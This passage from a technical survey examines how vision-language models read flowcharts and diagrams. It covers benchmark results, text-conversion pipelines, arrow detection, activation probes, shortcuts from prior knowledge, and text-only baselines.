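| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.93 | 82.77 | 91.04 | 62.34 |
| GPT-4o | 95.13 | 58.31 | 79.10 | 46.75 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.89 | 91.78 | 35.82 | 16.88 |

The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's extracted items that weren't in the chart also rose with edge density, from 0.3% at low density to 10.1% at high density, even with thinking turned on.

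The shape of the chart also matters. GPT-4o's extraction precision was 94.5% on trees but 76.9% on graphs, which are only slightly larger on average. Its precision was highest on straight sequences, at 96.9%, even though they have about three times as many nodes. However, the sequence result isn't fairly comparable, because models only had to list the nodes and their values, while for trees and graphs they also had to say which node leads to which.

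Zinat and colleagues conclude that a model can extract data well and still reason badly. Their example is Llama 3.2 90B, which was among the best at extraction and among the worst at answering questions. However, it often wrote its answers in the wrong format, and the automatic scoring marked them wrong. The smaller Llama 3.2 11B scored close to zero until the researchers pulled out its answers by hand, which raised its accuracy to 21.53%. Formatting probably also explains some of the gap between the 90B model's extraction and question-answering results.

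The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence. They extracted data almost equally well, but thinking raised multi-step accuracy by 13 points, or 10 questions. Five of those were sums and five were unanswerable questions, which may not involve following a path. To say that a chart doesn't give the number of free throws, for example, a model mainly has to avoid guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash got all 23 unanswerable questions right but only 59% of the sums.

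Sums on graphs were the hardest questions. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 88.9% of the connections in graphs but got only 5 of 13 sums (38%) right. If a sum needs three values and the model reads each correctly 88.9% of the time, it should get all three right about 70% of the time. Thirteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that the model also has trouble finding all the relevant paths.

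People find these charts hard too. In an earlier study with similar charts, crowdsourced participants correctly answered 68% of questions about the order of events and 64% of the sums. The best model scores on *ProcVQA* were 94% for order and 74% for sums. The questions differed, so the margins are only approximate.

All 21 models were marked wrong on a question about a chart of a basketball game between the University of Maryland (UMD) and the University of North Carolina (UNC). The question was "How many times did UMD Offense transition from UNC Offense?" The chart shows three routes from UNC Offense to UMD Offense, through a made shot (22 times), through a missed shot (24) and directly (23). The answer key gives their sum, 69. Eight models missed the direct arrow and answered 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 23, the number on the direct arrow, which would be right if "transition"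 meant an immediate step. *ProcVQA* also asks this question about a tree, and classes it there as single-step. The two Gemini models may have read the chart correctly but interpreted the question differently.

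## When a model fails, did it misread the picture or reason badly?

The two wrong answers to the basketball question, 46 and 23, probably had different causes, but both scored zero. To tell such failures apart, researchers can change one part of the task and see whether the answers improve. They can replace the picture with a text version of the graph, or keep the picture and add help with the arrows. They can also search the model's activations for information that never reaches its answer.

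### Answering from text instead of the picture

TextFlow, the two-stage method of Ye and colleagues, separates reading from reasoning. First a VLM writes out the chart in Graphviz, Mermaid or PlantUML. Then a language model, which may be the same one, answers the question from that text alone. In Graphviz, the first decision in the login flowchart would become lines like these:

- C [label="Correct?" shape=diamond]
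- C -> D [label="Yes"]
- C -> E [label="No"]

With Graphviz as the format, two 2024 models became more accurate. On FlowVQA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 80.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 76.6% to 82.7%. On FlowLearn's simulated charts, GPT-4o's rose from 60.3% to 72.8% and Claude's from 77.0% to 80.6%.

Setting these results beside those with correct Graphviz text, with and without the graph tools, shows where GPT-4o's FlowVQA errors came from:

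| What GPT-4o worked from | Fact retrieval | Applied scenario | Flow referential | Topological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 73.83 | 68.16 | 69.80 | 58.91 | 65.69 |
| Its own text | 88.15 | 81.34 | 72.65 | 78.75 | 80.10 |
| Correct text | 90.12 | 79.35 | 76.35 | 89.73 | 85.39 |
| Correct text and tools | 86.91 | 79.35 | 72.08 | 99.76 | 88.23 |

The largest gain, 14 points, came from text that GPT-4o had written itself from the same picture. The model could evidently read much of the content behind the questions it got wrong when answering directly, so those errors aren't clearly either misreading or bad reasoning. Writing out the graph makes the model go over every arrow before it answers, and the extra output may help whatever it contains.

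Giving the two-stage system correct text, as if it had read the picture perfectly, added another 5 points, mostly on topological questions. This removed only about a quarter of its remaining errors. Tools then fixed nearly all the topological errors that were left, so those must have been mistakes in counting or searching. Tools did not help with applied scenarios, and they lowered the flow referential score.

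Claude's errors had a different cause. Ye and colleagues inspected 50 and traced most to mistakes in the written graph, where Claude often went wrong at decisions with several arrows in or out and sometimes reworded the labels. This is compatible with the GPT-4o results. Claude copied charts less accurately than GPT-4o (an edge F1 of 0.87, against 0.93) but reasoned better from correct text (90.6%, against 87.1%, on a smaller set of charts), so a larger share of its errors came from misreading the chart.

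Because the stages are separate, a different model can do either one. Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model, scored 64.1% when it answered directly from the picture and 64.6% when it did both stages. The score rose to 76.1% when GPT-4o reasoned over the same written graphs, so Qwen's reasoning had limited its score. The 7-billion-parameter version also read the pictures poorly. Its graphs had an edge F1 of only 0.28, and even GPT-4o scored only 59.6% using them.

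However, a model's score also depends on which text format replaces the picture. On the smaller set of charts, GPT-4o scored 87.1% with correct Graphviz text but 70.4% with correct PlantUML, which describes the same flowcharts with "if" and "while" blocks instead of a list of arrows. A researcher who had tried only PlantUML would have blamed far more of the errors on reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also ran a fairer test of orientation than FlowVQA's original experiment. Turning the charts upside down lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.3% when it answered from the picture, and from 80.1% to 74.9% when it answered from a Graphviz version of the chart. With Graphviz, the answering stage receives only the text, so the second drop probably comes from the copying stage, though a change in the order in which the text lists the steps could also contribute.

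### Adding the meaning of each arrow

*SRA* starts from written graphs of the same kind and changes how each link is described. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, uses the labels of the two linked nodes to classify each link as one of four relations: condition, cause, sequence, or "instantiation", where one node is an example of the other. In the login flowchart, the link from "Enter password" to "Correct?" would become a sequence, and the link from "Correct?" to "Open account" a condition.

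With Qwen-2.5 72B answering, total accuracy on FlowVQA rose from 68.7% to 71.3% for Graphviz text but only from 69.5% to 70.1% for Mermaid. With Graphviz, accuracy rose by a large margin on applied scenario questions and by 3.7 points on fact retrieval.

The new relations come from the words in the nodes and can't correct a misplaced arrow. Any gain must therefore come from the reasoning stage, where Qwen already had the connections but didn't make full use of them. But the method also gives Qwen some of DeepSeek-R1's interpretation of the chart. In a manual check of 500 samples, DeepSeek-R1's relations were right 86.2% of the time. Having Qwen label the relations itself would show how much of the gain comes from the format and how much from using a second model.

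### Pointing out the arrows

A different approach keeps the picture and adds information about the arrows. In *Arrow-Guided VLM*, Omasa, Koshihara and Morishige (2025) trained an object detector to find boxes, arrows, and the start and end of each arrow. A program then attaches the arrow ends to nearby boxes and lists what comes before and after each box. GPT-4o gets this list with the picture.

The test used 90 questions about 30 flowcharts, and people judged the answers:

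| Question type | Questions | Right with picture only | Right with arrow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Result of a decision | 50 | 41 | 45 |
| Previous step | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 90 | 72 | 80 |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 89%, which the abstract calls statistically significant. The totals alone don't establish that. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

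√(0.80 × 0.20 / 90 + 0.889 × 0.111 / 90) ≈ 0.054

so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 19 percentage points.

Because both versions answered the same questions, a paired analysis can be more precise. It uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. The table implies that the arrow list fixed at least nine answers and broke at least one. If it fixed exactly nine and broke one, the interval narrows to about 2 to 16 points, and McNemar's exact test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong answers, gives p = 0.02. If it fixed eleven and broke three, the net gain would still be eight, but p would be 0.06. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on a few answers. Each chart also has about three questions, and errors on the same chart may be correlated, which would weaken the evidence further.

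With GPT-4o as a second judge, the gain was smaller, from 68 right answers to 71. The interval for that difference runs from about −9 to 16 points.

The results by chart size fit the idea that crowded arrows are the problem. On charts with more than 22 arrows, the list raised right answers from 20 to 24 out of 30, while on charts with fewer than 13 arrows, the score was 28 with or without the list. When the list fixes an answer, GPT-4o could evidently do the reasoning and had trouble with the arrows. But a next-step question then requires hardly any reasoning, because the list already names the next step for every box. Knossos gives clearer evidence that lines are hard in themselves, since the trained model's edge F1 on real diagrams was 78.2 even with a perfect list of nodes.

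### Reading a model's activations

A third method examines the model while it works, rather than changing what it receives as the first two do. In *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late* (later revised as *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*), Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew simple diagrams of five lettered nodes in random colors and shapes, then asked Qwen3-VL 8B about node A or the edge between A and B.

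The model correctly named the color of node A 95.5% of the time and correctly identified whether an edge joined A and B 81.2% of the time. It scored 53.9% on the direction of that edge and 55.9% on whether a path of two arrows led from A to B. Guessing would give 50% on each of the last three questions. The first version of the paper reported 49.3% for direction and 58.3% for paths. Larger models do better, as GPT-5.4 did on the reversed UML diagrams.

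To find out whether the information was missing inside Qwen or merely unused, Yoshida and colleagues trained probes. Each layer of the model holds a vector h for every patch of the image and every word of the question. A probe takes one of these vectors and computes

scores = Wh + b

with one score for each possible answer, and picks the highest. Training sets the numbers in W and b. Since the probe only forms weighted sums, it can't do much reasoning of its own. If it gets the answer right, the vector must contain that answer in a fairly direct form.

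An early probe for the color of node A could output "red" at a patch with a red node without identifying that node as A. Because the test diagrams in each set all had the same layout, this shortcut gave 100% accuracy at A's position. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added an equal number of training diagrams in which the node or edge in question was missing, with "absent" as the correct answer. The probe then needed some evidence that A was in the diagram, as well as the color at the patch.

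With this fix, the probes could recover a node's color and shape from the vision encoder, mostly at patches near the node. They could recover most facts about edges only later, in the language model, at the words in the question that name the two nodes. They could recover edge direction there even though the model's answers were close to chance. The evidence for paths was weaker, because the probes' accuracy improved only a little even at those words.

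The revised paper repeats the test on charts from FlowVQA with at most ten nodes. The probes beat chance on every property, including direction and paths, even in the vision encoder. In the language model, however, direction was readable only in the middle layers and had faded by the last one, unlike with the simpler diagrams.

This replication tested a narrow set of cases. Every question about an edge or path concerned the same two nodes, "Return True" and "End", and the probes for each of these questions were tested on variants of a single flowchart. The hundred test images per answer differ mainly in their colors and line styles. Mermaid also positions nodes partly based on the arrows, so reversing an arrow may move the boxes. A probe could then infer the arrow's direction from the layout instead of the arrowhead.

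### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The scoring makes it easier for a probe to look successful. For each layer, Yoshida and colleagues take the highest accuracy at any position and compare it with chance. Suppose 250 positions each have a true accuracy of 50% on a two-way question. With 200 test diagrams, the best position would score about 60% by luck if the positions' results were independent. Neighboring patches resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller. Averaging over several layouts doesn't remove it, because the best position is chosen separately for each layout.

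The "absent" answer lowers accuracy instead. All the test diagrams contain the edge in question, so a probe that finds nothing useful and outputs "absent" is always wrong and scores well below 50%. The problem arises when a vector reveals that the edge exists but not which way it points. A probe there would pick one of the two directions at random and score around 50%, and the best of many such positions would pass by chance. Choosing the position on one half of the test diagrams and scoring it on the other half would solve this.

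Even a genuine signal may play no part in the answer. To test for this, Yoshida and colleagues erased the vectors that the probes could read, replacing them with an average of the others, and asked the model the same question again. As a control, they erased the same number of vectors at random positions. These results are from the first version of the paper:

| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | Readable vectors erased | Random vectors erased |
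|---|---|---|---|
| Node color | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 |
| Edge exists | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Edge direction | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 |
| Two-arrow path | 58.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 |

For node color, the model relied on the vectors the probe picked out, since without them it did no better than guessing. The test can't work for direction, because the model was already guessing before the vectors were removed. The score for paths also had little room to fall.

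When asked whether an edge exists, the model scored well above chance both before and after the erasure, so it didn't need the vectors that the probe could read. It may have used information spread over many patches, or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Either way, a successful probe doesn't show where the model gets its answer.

The best evidence that Qwen received usable information about direction comes from further training, not from probes. Yoshida and colleagues trained the model on 4,900 diagram questions, once changing only the language model and once changing the vision encoder as well:

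| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Language model trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge color | 80.6 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Edge exists | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Edge direction | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Two-arrow path | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

Training the language model with the encoder frozen raised accuracy on direction questions by 17 points. The encoder's output must therefore have already contained enough information for at least 70.8% accuracy, which the language model had failed to use. Some of the gain might come from learning the question's vocabulary, since a model could read the arrow correctly but mix up the answer choices, "forward" and "backward". On path questions, training the language model alone added only 3 points, and training the encoder too added another 9, so part of that problem seems to lie in the encoder.

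*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* also locates the fault in the handoff between vision and language, in this case for charts. It reports that the correct coordinates of data points could be decoded from the vision encoder even when the model's answer was wrong, and that supplying the coordinates improved the answers substantially. The language side can fail in other ways too, since on ProcVQA thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions but did not help it extract data.

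In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) makes the stronger claim that, with photographs, the right answer is often present in a model's middle layers but has no effect on its output. He applied the models' final output step to their middle layers to see which word each layer would produce if processing stopped there. On yes/no questions about whether an object was in the photograph, the right answer came first in at least one middle layer in 68–91% of the errors, depending on the model. As with the probes, this figure counts the best of many results. Only one layer in a window of 12 to 21 had to be right, so a model whose top answer switched between "yes" and "no" from layer to layer would usually qualify.

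Zhang then copied internal states from photographs that the models had got right into ones they had got wrong. In tests of 44 to 50 pairs per model, this corrected at most one answer at any layer and position. But the two photographs in each pair had to have opposite right answers. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the copied state comes from a photograph where "no" is right, so it pushes the model towards the answer it already gives. The failure to produce a "yes" this way is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses its own signal.

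### Do patches break up the arrows?

In *EdgeFlow*, Dou, Hassani and Wei (2026) explain missed arrows by how the model divides the image into patches. Patch boundaries often cut through thin lines and small arrowheads. The pieces stand out less than a solid shape or a word would, so the model misses the edge or gets it wrong. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) makes a similar argument about charts, where the model receives a single bar as a collection of patches and has to learn to combine them.

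The encoder must keep some information about an arrow's direction, because training the language model alone raised Qwen's score to 70.8%. The results suggest that the pieces of that information survive but are hard to put together. Any stretch of a line shows its color and whether it is solid or dashed, and Qwen scored 80.6% on questions about color and 85.7% on questions about line style. To tell the direction, it has to find both nodes and the arrowhead between them, and for a path it has to do this twice. Yoshida and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gap.

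The size of the patches seems to matter less than one might expect. Drawing larger nodes and edges left the pattern of probe results unchanged, and doubling the image resolution didn't help models much with the tightly wound spirals. The edge maps of Dou and colleagues, extra images that show only outlines, don't settle the question either. They helped a lot on noisy industrial charts but hardly at all on clean ones. The model also cuts the edge map into patches, so the gain more likely came from a cleaner picture than from less fragmentation.

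Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, blame training instead. In most diagrams, the text and the positions of the nodes give strong hints about what connects to what, so a model can learn to rely on those hints and neglect the edges between nodes. The researchers trained an image encoder on artificial diagrams without such hints, and it became better at recognizing edges. If their encoder also divided images into patches, as most do, then patches alone don't prevent a model from learning about arrows.

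Models may also have seen too few descriptions of direction in training to learn it. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training text of LLaVA-1.5, a model that scored 50.0% on edge direction. Only 161 of the 558,128 samples from its first training stage and 646 of the 665,298 from its second described which way an arrow points. LLaVA's encoder may also contribute to the failure. The model uses CLIP, and an earlier probing study (Yoshida, 2024) found that CLIP didn't represent edge direction in any compact form.

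Shifting the same diagram a few pixels at a time would directly test the patch explanation, because the arrowhead would sometimes fall inside one patch and sometimes across two or more. If splitting the arrowhead causes the errors, accuracy should drop when it falls across patches and recover when it falls inside one.

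## Can a model answer correctly without using the picture?

A right answer can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one, because the model may have taken a shortcut, meaning it reached the answer without reading the part of the diagram that the question is about. For example, a model asked what happens after a third wrong password could guess that the account locks.

### Shortcuts on the login flowchart

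If the login flowchart comes from a popular help page that was in a model's training data, the model might recognise the picture and answer from memory of the page's text, without reading the arrows.

A model that has never seen the chart before could still use recalled knowledge to answer. For example, it could read "Third attempt?" and "Lock account" in two of the boxes and infer the connection from recalled knowledge of how passwords work. This shortcut uses only the words in the picture.

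The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. If a question asks what happens after a third wrong password, and the options are "Lock account", "Water the plants", "Boil the pasta" and "Print the ticket", a model can choose the right one without the chart. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

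Meaningless labels would expose the first two shortcuts. If "Third attempt?" becomes E and "Lock account" becomes F, the question becomes "Which box follows E if the answer is Yes?", and knowing about passwords no longer helps. Ye and colleagues point out that the random words in *FlowLearn*'s simulated charts have the same effect.

Reversing one arrow while keeping every word would detect all three shortcuts. If the arrow ran from "Lock account" to "Third attempt?", the right answer to "Does an arrow lead from 'Third attempt?' to 'Lock account'?" would change from yes to no. A model that relied on memory, knowledge or wording would still answer yes. A model that can't read arrows might also answer yes, so the lettered version is a useful second check. Turning FlowVQA's charts upside down can't detect any of these shortcuts, because it leaves every right answer unchanged.

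### Familiar and unfamiliar connections

Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, compared diagrams with and without familiar content. For each experiment, they generated 1,000 synthetic diagrams, each with 2 to 9 entities, such as a cow, chosen at random from a list of 377 and joined by random arrows. They selected 1,001 real diagrams from AI2D and a collection of food webs, covering six sciences from ecology to geology.

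Every question had four options. Some were about entities (which one is in the diagram, or how many there are) and others about relations (which things are connected, or how many connections one of them has). For the real diagrams, the team also wrote questions that call for background knowledge, such as "Which is not the predator of Krill?" The tests ran from June to September 2024:

| Accuracy (%) | Average of nine models | GPT-4o |
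|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, recognising a text label | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| Synthetic, counting text labels | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic, recognising a connection | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Synthetic, counting connections | 52.6 | 70.2 |
| Real, recognising an entity | 82.6 | 93.1 |
| Real, counting entities | 61.8 | 82.3 |
| Real, recognising a relation | 68.7 | 84.1 |
| Real, counting relations | 54.5 | 72.9 |

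The rows for real diagrams cover only the questions that require knowledge. The models' accuracy at recognising relations was about 10 points higher on real diagrams than on synthetic ones, although these questions should be harder, since the diagrams are more cluttered and the reader has to know what a predator is. Hou and colleagues suspected that the models were filling in the relations from what they already knew.

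To test this, they made a second set of synthetic diagrams in which arrows join only entities with related meanings. They measured relatedness by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They allowed an arrow only if the similarity was above 0.5, which left 1,901 possible relations, fewer than 3% of all pairs.

Their results table has two columns for each of two questions. The first question is which of four pairs is connected, and the second is how many entities are connected to a given one. The "random" columns are for the original synthetic diagrams and the "familiar" columns for the new ones:

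| Accuracy (%) | Which pair, random | Which pair, familiar | How many, random | How many, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 61.6 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 82.8 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 70.3 | 81.4 | 63.8 | 60.7 |
| Average of nine models | 58.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 53.3 |

GPT-4V gained 12.8 points on the first question and lost 1.6 on the second. With one question per diagram, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is real but the loss could easily be noise. All nine models gained on the first question, but only five did on the second.

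A model relying on recalled knowledge would produce this pattern. If a cow and a sheep are joined and the other options are unrelated pairs, a model can pick the cow and the sheep without looking at the arrows, because it knows that cows and sheep go together. That knowledge wouldn't help it count the arrows that touch the cow.

The flat counting scores also make it less likely that the familiar diagrams were just easier to read. They don't rule this out, because so few pairs are related that the two sets may have different numbers of arrows. Keeping each drawing and changing only its labels would remove this doubt.

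The other evidence in the study is weaker. On real diagrams, the models did worse on questions about relations as the number of entities grew, but not on questions about entities. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't really understand relations, but a model that reads the arrows and makes some errors would show the same decline. In a case study, they removed all the arrows from a food web or replaced them with random ones, and GPT-4o gave the same answers as before to a question about predators and another about the number of food chains. This is an example of a shortcut, but it comes from only one diagram.

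The figures support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that the models' success with diagrams is "an illusion". GPT-4o recognised 76.6% of random connections, where knowledge is no help and guessing gives 25%, so it must have read many of the arrows. Its score was 6 points higher when the content was familiar.

### Reversed arrows and lettered boxes

More recently, Cheng and colleagues tested models on UML diagrams with sensible and reversed arrows. GPT-5.4 did equally well on both, while eight open models scored an average of 33 points lower when the arrows were reversed. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the class names with initials, so that "Dog" and "Animal" became D and A. This shows whether a model that fails on a reversed arrow can read the arrow at all.

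Qwen3 32B could clearly read inheritance arrows. Averaged over three image sizes, it read 98.9% of the arrows between lettered boxes correctly, but only 50.6% of the reversed arrows between named boxes, so the names must have interfered. InternVL3.5 4B scored only 12.4% with lettered boxes, partly because it could answer "Unknown", which counted as wrong. Its score of 1.7% on reversed arrows is therefore no evidence of bias.

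Instructions alone don't prevent the problem, since the prompts explained the UML notation and told the models to use only the picture and ignore prior assumptions. Doubling the pictures' height and width didn't help either, and the open models still lost about 33 points.

However, the lettered diagrams come from the two-class ones, so GPT-5.4's lower score with three classes could be due to either the misleading names or the extra class and arrow.

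*CounterCount* (2026) found the same kind of bias outside diagrams by pairing ordinary images with versions that have an unusual number of some feature. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. People's accuracy stayed close to 100%.

A reversal should ideally be paired with an edit that doesn't affect the answer. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* does this with written versions of flowcharts, deleting, reversing or redirecting edges that are either relevant or irrelevant to the question. After one relevant edit, the main model tested, Qwen3.5 122B, almost never gave the original answer, while irrelevant edits usually didn't change its answer, so it was evidently using the text it received. The same pair of edits in a picture would show whether a model's answer changed because of the relevant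 arrow or just because the diagram looked odd.

### Trying to separate the shortcuts

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each shortcut separately in *CHIMERA*. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia and kept 1,500 for testing. The set includes bar charts, maps and scientific diagrams. Models have probably seen Wikipedia's pictures in training. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each diagram as a list of triples, such as "Third attempt? – leads if yes to – Lock account", and wrote four multiple-choice questions about it.

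Each diagram has three versions: the original picture, a plain graph drawn from the triples, and the triples written out as sentences. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of 15 open models from seven families:

| Version | Recognising entities | Understanding relations | Using knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 80.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| Redrawn graph | 76.1 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
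| Sentences | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.1 |

To test whether models remember images, Chi and colleagues compare their performance on the original picture and the redrawn graph. The graph is cleaner and should be easier to read, but the models did about 2 points better on the original, perhaps because they had seen it before. Redrawing could also have made the questions harder. It turns a bar chart into boxes and arrows, and models read arrows poorly. It may also lose information, since four people who checked a sample judged that the triples left something out in 14–29% of the diagrams.

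Comparing question types can suggest whether models are answering from recalled knowledge. Recognising entities ought to be the easiest task, yet the models scored at least 5 points lower on it than on the other three, where knowledge is more useful. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's construction, because the researchers discarded diagrams whose entity questions Gemini could answer without the picture but didn't apply that filter to the other questions. Entity questions may also simply be harder, since models score about 2 points lower on them on average even when given everything as sentences.

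A few weak models also add a lot to the average gap. BLIP-3 scored 42.9% on entities and over 72% on everything else. Without BLIP-3, the average gap falls from 5.8 points to 4.0. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the gap is less than 1 point.

To test whether the wording gives away answers, Chi and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank one and asked only the entity questions. They report an effect of about 15%, apparently measured from the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, Llama 3.2 90B correctly guessed that a TV channel's colour in a missing graph was teal. One correct guess is weak evidence, since a quarter of random guesses are right, but accuracy consistently above 25% shows that the text contains clues.

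These three effects can't be added together, because each comes from a different comparison. Testing with a blank picture also can't fully separate answers based on wording from answers based on knowledge, since a model might already know a channel's colours. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a finer test that hides both the picture and the question, leaving only the answer options. If a model still picks "Lock account", the clue must be in the options.

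All 15 models in the study are open, so it gives no estimate for GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Qwen2.5-VL 72B relied less on wording than the 3-billion-parameter version did, but a trend among open models is weak evidence about closed models with different training.

### Taking the picture away

The text-only baseline, a model's score when it sees the question but not the picture, is easy to measure for closed models too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects it for chance with this formula:

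share kept = (score without picture − chance) / (score with picture − chance)

The correction can change the results substantially. On two benchmarks, a small model kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy, but these figures fell to 27% and 66% after the correction.

*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 59.3% on AI2D without the diagram and 84.5% with it. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept (59.3 − 25) / (84.5 − 25), or 58%, of its above-chance accuracy without the diagram. Many of the questions are about primary-school science, which a language model knows well. Input order also affected accuracy, which was only 69.3% when the question came before the diagram.

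There don't seem to be any published text-only scores for the newest frontier models on flowchart questions. The nearest evidence is from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks covering university subjects, video and medicine. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, before any correction for chance.

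The table sets one of those results beside benchmarks of diagrams and charts. The last column applies the formula to the published scores:

| Benchmark and model | Without picture (%) | With picture (%) | Chance (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 (university subjects) | 47.9 | 76.0 | 25 | 45 |
| AI2D, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.3 | 84.5 | 25 | 58 |
| FlowchartQA, trained model (2023) | 35.0 | 74.0 | 32.6 | 6 |
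| FigureQA, trained models (2017) | 50.0 | 72.4 | 50 | 0 |

Without the picture, a model has almost nothing to guess from in FlowchartQA and FigureQA, because their content is random and their answers are balanced, but it has a lot to guess from in AI2D. FlowVQA, which uses meaningful how-to charts, could fall anywhere in between. Its topological questions are probably much harder to guess than its applied scenarios.

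How much the picture helps also varies widely among other kinds of benchmarks. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the picture added about 1 point on a set of expert medical questions but 77 points on questions about scanned documents. Newer models still depend on the picture for many questions. On the image questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it.

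### How the test itself can mislead

A model's score without the picture depends on how the prompt handles its absence. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to screen out questions that can be answered without the picture will therefore miss some of them.

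A model may also decline to answer, which lowers its score even if the question is easy to guess. On *ReactBench*'s chemical reaction diagrams, models given only the question scored below 7% on reading numbers and below 10% on reasoning. The paper concludes that the questions contain no usable clues. But it reports that models which reason before answering consistently noticed the missing diagram and declined, so their low scores don't show whether they could have guessed.

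Most models don't reliably point out that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with and without images. Accuracy fell from 35.5% with images to 21.0% without them, and only 9.2% of the text-only answers mentioned the missing image.

A model can also answer correctly by luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave a model three attempts at each of 522 visual tasks without the picture. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, so most of its successes were lucky guesses at questions with two likely answers. Some questions, however, contain a clue that helps on every attempt. One mentions a "muddy channel" and rescue workers and asks what physical process created the channel, which makes a flood an obvious guess.

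### Can a question be weak and the model still look?

If a model can answer a question correctly without the picture, that question can't test whether a model uses the picture. But the result doesn't show how the model answers when it has the picture. GPT-5.1 might answer "Lock account" from general knowledge when the login flowchart is missing, and still follow the arrows when the flowchart is there.

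Anyone can answer whether elephants inherit from mammals without seeing the UML diagram, so a diagram with the arrow pointing the right way is a weak test of whether a model reads it. Both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 32B could do well on such diagrams. When the arrow was reversed, GPT-5.4 was right just as often, so it must have been using the arrow. Qwen3 32B did worse, so it often either didn't read the arrow or didn't rely on it.

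Asadi and colleagues likewise don't claim that models never use images. They propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. When they compared three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro and 77% of MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA.

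These drops exaggerate the role of shortcuts. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the questions, and the filter would remove them all even if they contained no clues. The questions that survive are also ones where GPT-5.1's own guess was wrong. When it can't read the image and falls back on that guess, it is sure to fail. That may be why its 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

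A low text-only score doesn't prove that a model follows the arrows, because hiding the picture also hides the words in the boxes. When the picture is visible, the model could still read "Third attempt?" and "Lock account" and guess the arrow between them. Hou and colleagues found this shortcut, and detecting it requires changing the labels or arrows.

### Do the supporting boxes explain the answer?

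Another approach is to identify which parts of the chart support an answer, which *Follow the Flow* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calls flowchart attribution. If the answer is that a third wrong password locks the account, the supporting nodes would be "Correct?", "Third attempt?" and "Lock account".

The benchmark has 1,238 questions and answers about 953 FlowVQA charts, redrawn in four colour styles. GPT-4 marked the nodes in each chart's Mermaid code that support each answer, and two people checked them. On average, an answer has three supporting nodes. The team left out questions about the number of nodes or edges, since the whole chart would support those answers.

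The FlowPathAgent system outlines the boxes in the picture and marks each with a letter. It then writes the chart as Mermaid code and uses graph tools to find the nodes that support the answer. Its node F1 was 77.2. GPT-4o scored 70.8 when it received the picture with lettered boxes, but only 3.7 when it had to give the boxes' coordinates. The low score must come mostly from trouble locating boxes in the picture, since GPT-4o could often identify the right ones by letter.

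The same difficulty may affect newer models. *DRAGON* (2026), which scores models on the visual evidence for answers about diagrams and charts, reports low scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on most of its datasets. A low score doesn't show that the model used a shortcut to reach its answer.

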